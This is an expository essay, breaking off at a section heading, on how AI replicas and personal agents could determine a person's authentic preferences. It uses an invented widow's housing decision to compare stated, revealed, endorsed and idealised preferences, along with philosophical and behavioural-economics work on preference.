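# Deciding a person's authentic preferences when AI models represent them

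## What it means for an AI model to stand in for a person

A replica is an AI model built from data about one real person to answer or choose as that person would. A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, such as by sending messages, buying things or filing documents, whether or not it imitates that person. The principal is the real person whom either system represents.

Anyone who represents another person has to work out what that person wants. Lawyers, doctors, guardians and relatives have long had this difficult job. An AI model differs in scale. A company can build a replica of someone from a single interview or a folder of old messages, and the replica will then answer any number of questions the person has never considered.

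Some people already use replicas at work. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications so that it could help him with drafts. He then gave his more than 1,000 employees access to the agent so that they could talk to it before bringing a matter to him. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but he said the students "actually want to meet me."

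### How a language model imitates one person

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text from very large amounts of text. Developers who want it to imitate someone start with a general-purpose model and adapt it to the person in one or more of three ways. They can write a profile (age, history, opinions, turns of phrase) and include it in the instructions the model receives before each conversation. They can use retrieval, in which software searches the person's records for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input with the question. Or they can train the model further on the person's own messages and essays, which shifts its internal settings towards that person's tone and tastes. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes a common combination in which developers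 use further training to capture the person's manner and retrieval to supply the facts.

All three methods depend on what the records contain. Annoni and his co-authors imagine a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit that is asked about his favourite place to take photographs. If the records hold no answer, the model either responds that the answer is unavailable or generates a guess from general knowledge. That guess may be correct, but it is based on information about people like Parfit, not on his own records.

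### Ruth and her three answers

Ruth is an invented person. She is 61, her husband died in the spring, and a company has built a replica of her from a two-hour interview and ten years of her email. The question is whether she wants to stay in her house, move near her daughter, or spend a year abroad first.

Ruth's messages to her daughter suggest that she wants to move. For years she has complained about the length of the drive, and she recently asked what small houses cost in her daughter's town. But the receipts in the same mailbox suggest that she wants to stay in her house. Since the funeral she has paid for a new boiler and ordered asparagus plants, which give no proper crop for two or three years. In the interview she said, without much hesitation, that she wanted a year in Portugal before she settled anything.

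Each piece of this evidence can be discounted. A mother may write "we should live closer" out of affection. A boiler that fails in November needs replacing no matter who ends up in the house. People probably answer an open question more boldly when it comes from a friendly stranger than when it comes from a daughter. The replica still has to produce an answer, and that answer can depend on details that have little to do with Ruth. The retrieval software will tend to fetch her messages to her daughter if the question mentions her daughter, and material about Portugal if it mentions plans for the coming year.

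Part of the difficulty lies in the word "wants", which covers at least four things.

- A stated preference is what a person says they want when someone asks. A man whose children ask what he would like for his birthday says "nothing", and that is his stated preference, whatever he is hoping for.
- A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices suggest they want. A woman who pays for a gym and spends every free evening at the cinema reveals a preference for films.
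- An endorsed preference is one that a person accepts as their own when they reflect on it. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to stop. If she thinks it over and stands by the wish to stop, she endorses that wish and disowns the craving.
- An idealised preference is what a person would want if they were better informed, reasoned more clearly or reflected for longer. A diner orders a soup without knowing that it contains nuts, to which he is allergic. Had he known, he would have wanted something else.

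An authentic preference is one that counts as the person's own under some stated standard, and the standards lead to different answers. Ruth's wish to spend a year in Portugal is a stated preference, while her boiler is at best evidence of a revealed one. Her remarks to her daughter are also stated preferences, but she made them to a different listener and mostly in different years, so even going by what she says gives two answers. Nobody has yet asked her which of these wishes she stands by. If her daughter is thinking of taking a job in another city and has not mentioned it, Ruth's idealised preference may differ from everything in the record.

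### Predicting, advising and acting

People ask a system that stands in for someone to do three jobs: predict what the person would say, advise the person, and act in the person's name.

Prediction is the easiest of these to check, because a researcher can put the same question to Ruth and to her replica and compare the answers. It helps to judge style and substance separately, since a replica that has picked up her jokes and her way of signing off may still be wrong about Portugal. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* reports a 2026 study by Liang Chen of 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and real customers. Chen gave language models the same conversation histories and compared their next replies with what the customers had said. Among customers who never paid, the rate of resistance was 25.1% in the real conversations and 13.5% in the simulated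 ones. Real non-buyers tended to say "not now" and stop, while the simulated ones asked about the price. The distinction between style and substance also applies to Ruth's replica, though the numbers do not, because Chen simulated generic customers rather than named people.

If Ruth asks for advice from a replica that predicts her perfectly, she hears her own opinion again, including any mistake in it. If she believes that she can let the house while she is away, but her insurance forbids it, the replica will repeat her error. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out delegated tasks, makes the same point with an example of two analysts who read the same evidence but recommend different forecasts because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but only one reflects the judgement of the analyst whom the system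 represents, and a system that predicts that analyst faithfully can reproduce the analyst's mistakes. The survey therefore calls for evaluators to score agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work.

Good advice depends partly on knowing the person. An adviser who knows that Ruth hates driving at night will do better than one who doesn't. But the adviser also needs to know about insurance, rents and how the first year of widowhood tends to change people's plans, and needs some sense of when to disagree with her. A replica doesn't gain any of this by representing Ruth more accurately.

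A replica that acts in Ruth's name also needs authority to do so, because a lease it signs binds her. Her husband could probably have predicted her choice of car, holiday and restaurant for thirty years, but this never gave him the power to sell her car. Authority comes from the principal's permission, or from the law when the principal cannot give it. Ruth also has not decided yet, so a replica that predicted "a year abroad" and booked the flights would be making the decision for her, even if it had correctly predicted what she was going to choose.

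A model can also have more or less authority to act for a person. Xu and colleagues point out that collecting a missing piece of information, recommending a conclusion, approving its release and accepting a new commitment involve different decision rights. Ruth might happily let a system look up rents in Porto and recommend a flat, but not write to an estate agent about her house.

Other people can also use a model's knowledge of a person for their own ends. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, built a chatbot from her text messages with her 15-year-old son and from documents that set out her values and family rules. She intended it to advise him while she travelled, but he asked it how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago. Its reply began with how much she values new experiences.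 "I was manipulated by my own reasoning," Baldeo said. The chatbot predicted what would persuade her, on behalf of the other party to the negotiation, but it had no power to grant the permission itself.

Companies deliberately model their customers. Market Business News' *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* describes two field experiments with about 330,000 customers, in which a bank used models of its customers to choose how to present offers to them. Take-up rose by a relative 6% for a credit card and 25% for payroll transfers. The size of the effect is uncertain because the consultancy Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs most of its authors, the credit card result was only marginally significant, and customers in the new scheme also received more varied messages. It is clearer that the models served the bank's interests, since it wanted to understand its customers in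 order to sell to them, and that goal didn't depend on whether they needed another credit card.

### The dispute over "digital twin"

Companies and many academics call replicas "digital twins". The term comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical system, kept up to date by a continuous stream of data. A car's dashboard display qualifies because it updates from sensors in the vehicle, as Annoni and colleagues explain, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise it is.

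Annoni and colleagues argue that companies overclaim when they call a system a person's "twin". They distinguish three things the term might mean. On a behaviourist reading, a system is someone's twin if people who know that person cannot reliably tell its output from the person's own. A representational reading also requires the system to have access to the facts, memories and experiences that make up the person's life, and to behave consistently across work, family and friendships. A phenomenal reading adds conscious experience like the person's own. Annoni and colleagues hold that current systems are not twins on any of these readings.

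The evidence on the behaviourist reading is thin. It rests largely on a 2024 paper by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings and put ten questions to both Dennett and the model. Dennett experts then tried to pick out his real answer from among five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and readers of a philosophy blog did about as well. So the model failed to pass for Dennett, but the experts still chose one of its answers over his about half the time. The study covers one philosopher and one model, which is now several generations old.

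The more durable arguments do not depend on the quality of the model. Records capture a small part of a life, and people behave differently when they know that someone is recording. People also change while a trained model stays the same, a problem that retrieving recent email only partly solves. And a model can be right for the wrong reasons. It might infer that Parfit took photographs because many men of his background did, when the cause was a series of trips to Venice. This last argument seems the most serious for anyone trying to learn a person's preferences, since a guess based on similar people will fail where the person differs from them. If a replica predicts that Ruth will stay put for a while because most widows of 61 do, it will be wrong if she is one of those who leave.

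Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp (2025) dislike the label for the opposite reason. They object that a twin is a separate individual who merely resembles you, whereas these systems aim to simulate you in particular, and they propose "AI SIM", for AI Simulated Mind. Annoni and colleagues reply that this name suggests even more psychological fidelity than the systems have. They are more favorable to "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine", though they do not settle on a replacement. They worry that relatives who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may defer to a system that talks like her, even when the relatives have relevant information that it lacks. Annoni and colleagues cite experiments on how metaphors sway opinion about crime, but none on the word "twin", and they ask for research into how users respond to different labels.

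Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, keep the word "twin" precisely because twins resemble each other but are plainly two people. Their "twin agents" represent an absent colleague's knowledge, perspective and manner of communicating. They treat impersonation as a design failure, and a twin agent should never commit to actions on the person's behalf. The two papers disagree about the word "twin" but agree on most of the substance, including that the gap between the person and the model must stay visible.

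Andersson and Elmqvist also explain why the gap is a problem for people who consult the replica. Suppose Ruth's daughter asks it about her mother's plans, reads "a year in Portugal", and doubts the answer. The replica may have an incomplete picture of Ruth, the daughter may never have known this about her mother, or the language model may have made it up. The daughter can't tell which. Andersson and Elmqvist conclude that people cannot learn when to trust such a system, because they lack independent access to the person's real views. This is too strong when the person can still be asked, since the daughter could telephone Ruth, but it holds much better for the dead and the incapacitated. As they acknowledge, their claim comes from design discussions, not an experiment, but one remedy they propose is still sensible. The system would show the document behind each answer, so that the reader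 can judge the answer against something the person wrote.

The word "replica" is open to some of the same complaints. It should carry no suggestion that the copy is a good one.

### Products in late 2026

Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, a personal agent, in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that it competes with Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and that only paying subscribers in the United States could join the waitlist. Duet checks the user's connected accounts every few hours, prepares replies and continues tasks in the background. Its permissions follow the kind of division that Xu and colleagues draw. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that Duet needs approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, and that Anthropic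 bars it from trading securities or moving money between accounts even if the user approves. Duet can also misjudge what is urgent, and approval rules don't correct this kind of mistake about what the user wants.

The market-research company Listen Labs launched Listen Twins later the same month. It interviews real people at length, builds a replica of each, and lets client companies question a panel of more than a hundred replicas. A competitor, Simile, had raised $200 million in July for a similar product (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Listen Labs claims that its replicas' answers matched the distribution of real people's answers with 93% accuracy. That figure describes the group, which may be all a client needs to choose an advertisement, but it doesn't show how often a replica matches the person it stands in for. If sixty people in a hundred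 prefer one advertisement, their replicas could show the same sixty-forty split and still be wrong about eighty of the individuals. Listen Labs still recommends a full study with real people for high-stakes decisions.

Private individuals can use services such as the one described in Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words*, which builds a replica of a person from their documents or from an interview that an AI system conducts. The service is tiny, with 66 replicas according to its website. It marks every reply Known, Inferred or Unknown, where Known means that the reply comes from something the person said. Ruth's replica could use such labels, and they would help her daughter. But Ruth said that she wanted to live closer to her daughter and also that she wanted a year in Portugal first, and both statements would be marked Known.

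## Choosing which preferences count as the person's own

Before Ruth's replica can choose between her two statements, someone has to decide what makes a preference hers. It might be hers because she holds it now, because she endorses it on reflection, because she acquired it in a way she would accept, or because she would hold it if she knew more. A developer who picks one of these standards is also deciding what evidence to collect. Some psychologists and economists doubt that people have settled preferences that any of these standards could be used to identify.

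### What the person wants now

The simplest standard is to treat a person's present wishes as final. If Ruth says she wants a year in Portugal, the replica should report that. The main argument for this standard is that Ruth has authority over her own life, and a system that overrides her word because of a theory about her takes away some of that authority, even when the theory is good. It is also easy to check whether the replica meets the standard, since anyone can ask Ruth.

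Economists have usually trusted people's choices more than their words, because choosing one thing means giving up another. But a choice shows a preference only among the options the person had. If Ruth's husband refused to fly, her thirty years of holidays in Wales would be little evidence of whether she preferred Wales to Portugal.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, also argue for respecting choices even when they are erratic. Someone who knows that their choices shift with circumstances may still want the people who act for them to honour those choices. For example, many people order differently when they are hungry, but would still be annoyed if a waiter changed their order to correct for it.

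The obvious objection is that people want things by mistake. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. A helper who sticks to the stated wish brings nothing, while a sensible one brings the lemonade.

A defender of present wishes can answer that the helper should call out "there's only lemonade" and wait for a new wish. This is a good answer, and a personal agent should normally do the same. But it fails when the person can't be asked, which is often why people consult a replica.

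Some mistakes are also easy to identify without asking the person. Infante and colleagues accept household energy as an example, where rival suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs and customers often miss the cheapest. Anyone can rank identical products by price, so it is reasonable to say that these customers made a mistake. A flat in Porto and a small house in her daughter's town differ in more than price, so they can't be ranked this way.

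### What the person endorses

People sometimes have desires they want to be rid of. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's first-order desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will, which is the desire that succeeds in producing action.

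Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on a will that he does not want to have. A "wanton", by contrast, doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt was explaining free will, which he located in the agreement between a person's will and their second-order volitions, as the passages quoted in Pomona College's course notes show. But his theory also offers a standard for which desires a replica should treat as the person's own. Ruth may want to move and wish that she didn't, because she suspects that she is only running away from an empty house. A replica that applied Frankfurt's standard would not report the desire to move as hers.

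Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the addict's craving counts as his own only when he wants to have it, then that second-order desire seems to need a further desire behind it, and so on without end. The second-order desire also isn't obviously the more authentic one. A man from a strict household may wish he didn't want to dance on Sundays, and his friends may reasonably think his desire to dance is more truly his own than his disapproval of it.

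Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no higher-order question about it remains. He later put this in terms of satisfaction. A person who endorses a desire and has no interest in changing that endorsement doesn't need a third-order desire to support it. This stops the regress, because having no interest in change is not a further desire. But it also counts a desire as the person's own when they are satisfied because they are too tired to want anything different, as someone could easily be in the first year after a funeral.

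A more practical objection, which Christman takes up in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, is that most people never reach the self-knowledge and reflective endorsement that such theories require. Ten years of Ruth's email will contain hundreds of wishes but almost nothing about which of them she wants to act on. The developer could have the replica predict which wishes she would endorse, and the prediction might well be right, but it wouldn't mean that Ruth had endorsed them.

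### How the preference came about

Manipulation can make a person endorse a desire as well as have it. Alfred Mele gives an example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works nearly all the time because of values she developed over many years. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses her long hours as sincerely as Ann does. Ann's devotion seems to be her own and Beth's doesn't, and this difference comes from their histories rather than their present states of mind.

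John Christman had already proposed a theory of this kind in 1991. He started from the higher-order theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) explains that he added the process by which the person came to have their beliefs and desires. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele) quotes his central condition, that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing inhibited the person's reflection, and that it was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

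Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) provides the test case for such theories. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has shrunk, without the person noticing, to fit what they can get. Ruth, married to a man who would not fly, may have told her friends for decades that she didn't care for travel, and meant it. A replica that learns from those messages will describe a woman who likes to stay at home. If Ruth looked back and said she had talked herself out of travelling to keep the peace, Christman's test would discount the old messages, so her remark about Portugal, which she made after she was free to go, would count for more.

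Not every adjustment to circumstances is suspect. Elster distinguishes adaptation that happens without a person noticing from a deliberate effort to want what one can have. A runner whose knees give out, for example, may take up swimming and come to love it. Likewise, Ruth may have decided at 35 that her marriage mattered more to her than travel. In that case she has nothing to disown, though her emails would probably look much the same if her preferences had adapted without her noticing.

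Some critics think that too many preferences count as a person's own under Christman's theory. A woman who grew up believing that wives should obey may review her upbringing and approve of it, because it gave her the standards she judges it by. Christman can reply that her upbringing inhibited her reflection, but he then has to define inhibition without assuming that nobody who thinks clearly could approve of obedience. He and Dworkin both decline to assume this, and they accept that an autonomous person can have slavish desires. Their position is uncomfortable but probably right for replicas, because a company that ruled out its customers' preferences based on their content would be imposing its own.

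Other critics find the theory too strict. *Autonomy and History* compares it with a proposal by Mikhail Valdman, who holds that a desire becomes the person's own when they deliberate and decide it is worth keeping and acting on, whatever its origins. The article rejects both views as too demanding, since many autonomous desires had poor origins, never went through such deliberation, or both. A woman whose father forced her to practise the piano may love playing at forty without ever having deliberated about it. A desire's history therefore seems more useful for deciding whether to ask the person about it than for rejecting it.

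### What the person would want if they knew more

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would desire now if they foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. The economist John Harsanyi later distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. He defined the true ones as those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Richard Brandt proposed that rational desires are those that would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

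In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and surroundings, along with unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls the resulting person A+.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie will find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. He would want himself to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

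Earlier writers had mostly asked what the informed person would desire. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, because informing someone changes what they need, and the advice has to suit the life that A will actually lead. A+ does not want more information because he already has all of it, but A may need information badly. A Ruth who knew everything would know Portuguese and would not want lessons. If the replica reported that fully informed Ruth's own desires, it would advise the actual Ruth to move to Porto without learning the language.

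The advice is correct because of facts about the person and their situation, not because the advisor believes it. Railton compares wanting something with tasting sweetness. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar and the taster, and clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and his situation. Lonnie-Plus detects those facts, much as a thermometer detects a fever. Railton admits that giving someone that much knowledge may change their psychology, and so change the facts to be detected. He adds that even ordinary surveys, and simply thinking about one's preferences, tend to alter the preferences people express. Interviewing Ruth to learn about her would likewise tend to alter the preferences she expresses.

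Critics ask why these ideal conditions should have any authority over the person. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) argues that the analysis either lacks normative force or is circular. Ruth might ask why she should care what an all-knowing being would want for her. If the answer is that this being knows what is good for her, the theory assumes what it was meant to explain.

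For simple errors of fact, a good reply is that the correction serves a wish the person already has. Lonnie wants to feel better, and milk will not make him feel better. This reply gets weaker as the advisor becomes less like the person. David Sobel doubts that any single advisor could take in and compare all the lives open to someone, and Rosati and Joe Carlsmith question the authority of a self that has changed so much.

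### Yudkowsky's glass of bleach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, wanted a version of the ideal advisor that a computer could at least approximate. He compares the problem with writing a chess program. The programmer needs a definition of winning that a machine can check, so that the program can search for moves that lead to a win. Telling the programmer that the program should make good moves doesn't help. "Do what is good for Ruth" likewise has to be turned into a goal that a machine can check and search for ways to reach.

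His best example is a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An AI system with a perfect model of this person's decisions will predict that they choose the glass. If its job is to supply whatever it predicts they will choose, it will give them the bleach. Better prediction would not help, because the prediction is already correct.

In Yudkowsky's solution, the system models how the person decides and separates what they ultimately value from what they believe about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the decision again. The modeled person still wants to quench their thirst and stay alive, but now knows what is in the glass and so asks for water.

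He calls the result the person's extrapolated volition. His larger proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an extremely advanced AI system act on whatever most people's extrapolated volitions agree about. For a single person, Arbital describes three directions of extrapolation:

- More knowledge of facts and likely outcomes, as with the friend who would accept lemonade.
- More consideration of arguments. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.
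- More self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. Someone who campaigns against green shoes out of what they take to be kindness might stop if they could see how much bitterness was involved.

Arbital concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. That is Watson's objection to Frankfurt again.

The bleach case is unusually easy because the belief is clearly separate from the values, and the person would be grateful for the correction. One of Ruth's problems is similar. If her daughter is about to take a job in another city, a replica with that information can stop recommending a house near where her daughter lives now. But Ruth may also think that a good mother lives nearby, and it is hard to say whether that is a belief, which the system should check, or a value, which it should leave alone. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an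 accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

He also recognizes that more experience doesn't always correct a person's preferences. A version of him who was addicted to heroin would think taking it was an excellent idea, and he doesn't want the procedure to treat that as a reason to give him any. He suggests that the model judge possible futures by the person's current values. This handles the heroin case, but makes it harder to explain how someone could learn from a life they hadn't expected to like.

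A developer can try a rough version of the procedure with an ordinary language model by adding the news about the daughter to the replica's input and asking the question again. But the model has no separate list of Ruth's values to hold fixed, so its new answer may show what Ruth would want, or only what people generally write when a grown-up child moves away.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

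All of these standards assume that Ruth has a preference, or a set of values, before anyone asks. Experiments since the 1970s give reasons to doubt this.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, which is worth $3.95 on average. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. Participants first chose between the two bets in each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If choosing and pricing both reveal what people prefer, those 127 people preferred each bet to the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it.

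Infante and colleagues discuss two more experiments. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. These inconsistencies don't show which answers are mistaken, so the mug may be worth either $7.12 or $3.12 to a student.

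People also often fail to notice when someone changes their choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants detected no more than 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features, such as earrings, that the face they had picked did not have. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

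Ruth's record follows the pattern of these experiments fairly closely, although mugs and photographs of strangers are trivial and people surely know their own minds better about their homes. She gave one answer to her daughter and another to an interviewer, though neither conversation changed her options. Asking what would make her happiest doesn't avoid the problem, because people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about, as Infante and colleagues point out.

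### The case against purifying preferences

Many economists responded to such findings by treating the inconsistencies as errors and trying to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who supports the practice, calls it preference purification. Its best-known users are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue in *Nudge* that a cafeteria manager should arrange food so that customers choose better by their own judgement. Sunstein and Thaler equate that judgement with what customers would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This is close to Harsanyi's definition of true preferences.

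Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) describe the version closest to a replica. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments conflict. The doctor fits a statistical model to the answers. The model includes two supposed biases, a tendency to misjudge the weight of probabilities and an aversion to losses. The doctor then sets both biases to zero and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

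Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this approach models each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. Nobody has shown that such an agent exists. They test the idea with a customer called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but knows everything, reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner can work out how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. But there may be no fact about how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth to Joe. If there isn't, SuperReasoner makes no error when he takes whatever is at the front, and Joe's choice would still depend on the display even if he made no mistakes.

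A famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais shows the same thing in numbers. In one choice, $500,000 for certain competes with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, an 11% chance of $500,000 competes with a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, forbids this. Write *u* for how much the person values each prize, with nothing valued at zero. The two choices then imply:

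- Certain money preferred: *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2.5m) + 0.89 *u*($500,000), and so 0.11 *u*($500,000) > 0.10 *u*($2.5m).
- Larger prize preferred: 0.10 *u*($2.5m) > 0.11 *u*($500,000).

They cannot both be true. Leonard Savage, who helped to found the theory, made exactly these choices when he first saw the puzzle. He then redrew it as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that 89 of them made no difference to either choice. In both choices, the other 11 tickets offered either a sure $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure money, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues do not object to what he did, but they see no reason to think he found the only correct answer. Another person could reflect just as carefully and give up the sure money.

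The puzzle is also a problem for the doctor's statistical model, which treats such a chooser as someone who misjudges probabilities. The experimenter has told the chooser every probability, and the chooser would state them correctly if asked, so the chooser only behaves *as if* they had false beliefs.

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar, and immediately regrets it. It seems safe to say that she would prefer fruit if she were fully rational, and the evidence for this is her own concern and regret. This is persuasive in her case because her other attitudes all favour the fruit, but Joe has no such regrets. A defender could also define purified preferences as whatever the person would want if their attitudes were consistent, but Savage had two ways to become consistent, and the definition doesn't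 settle which one counts. The two sides may be closer than the first exchange suggested, since Infante and his co-authors acknowledged in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

They also accept a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must act on a patient's inconsistent answers may make them consistent, as long as nobody claims to have uncovered what the patient really wanted. Regularisation seems the right description of what a developer does when a replica turns ten years of Ruth's email into one ranking of three options. Someone may need the ranking, but her family should know that the developer's method produced part of it.

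### Making up one's mind

If Ruth has no settled preference, she can still form one. Savage did this when he thought through the lottery tickets and chose an answer he could accept. That preference is his own because he formed it, whether or not he had it beforehand. On this view, a replica should help Ruth make the decision.

Arbital considers how to help a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three toppings at once, or just let the person choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Another option is to work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that answer varies wildly with how the helper explains the circularity, Arbital recommends returning to the simpler kinds of help. The same test would suit Ruth's replica. If small changes in how it presents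 her situation change its prediction of what she would decide, the replica should leave the question to her.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, develop the idea for personalised language models. They describe one tradition in which a person discovers a true self that already exists, and another, which they trace to existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, in which people create themselves by choosing which of their desires and values to endorse. They suggest combining the two, so that a fairly stable self guides a person's choices in the short term and those choices reshape that self over the years.

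Their proposed system, iSAGE, would learn from material that the user selects, such as reflections on moral questions, past decisions and social media posts. It would describe what someone with the user's record tends to put first, and give its reasons and level of confidence. The user could accept or reject the description, and Giubilini and colleagues think that even rejecting it would teach the user something. In their example, Alex values family but has started a job with long hours and constant travel. The system would detect the growing gaps between her visits home, point out that her actions now put career ahead of family, and leave her to decide whether she wants to be that person. This last step is essential for self-creation, because a replica that silently updated Alex's values to "career first" would treat a busy year as a decision she had not made.

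Giubilini and colleagues present iSAGE as theory, and nobody has tested it. They worry that an environmentalist who learns how far short of their ideals they have fallen might give up on the cause. They also credit a reviewer with the concern that such a system could override a person's authority over themselves and make its own predictions come true. The choice-blindness research makes this danger more believable. In a later study, Johansson and his colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again. If a replica tells Ruth that she is the kind of person who stays put, that may lead her to stay.

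This approach also needs a living person who can think the matter over. If Ruth were unconscious, her family would have to use one of the other standards, or regularisation. The table shows what each would mean for her replica.

| Standard | What Ruth's replica should answer | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | "A year in Portugal first", with a note that she has also told her daughter she wants to live closer | Recent answers to the same question, with dates, from more than one listener |
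| Revealed preference | "Stay in the house, on weak evidence" | Choices she made when moving and travelling were both open to her |
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | "She has not yet said which wish she stands by" | Her own reflection after someone has shown her the conflict |
| History (Christman) | "Portugal, and discount the old remarks about disliking travel", if she rejects how that dislike arose | Her view of how each wish developed, and a check for pressure or self-deception |
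| Ideal advisor (Railton) and extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | "It depends on whether her daughter is leaving", followed by advice that fits the answer | Her daughter's plans, her finances, health and insurance, and a model that separates her values from her beliefs |
| Regularisation (Infante and colleagues) | One ranking of the three options, marked as partly the developer's construction | All of the above, and a stated rule for resolving conflicts |
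| Self-creation (Giubilini and colleagues) | "She has not decided, and here is what she has said and done so far" | Her decision, and signs that it holds when someone words the question differently |

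## Building the replica and testing it against the person

To build Ruth's replica, a company has to collect evidence about her, arrange it so a language model can use it, and have the model answer as she would. It can then ask Ruth the same questions and count how often the answers match. Researchers have done this with about 3,000 people since 2024. Some report that replicas match people's answers nearly as well as the people themselves do, and others that replicas barely beat guesses based on age, sex and politics. These reports conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different kinds of questions and measured success differently.

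### Collecting the evidence

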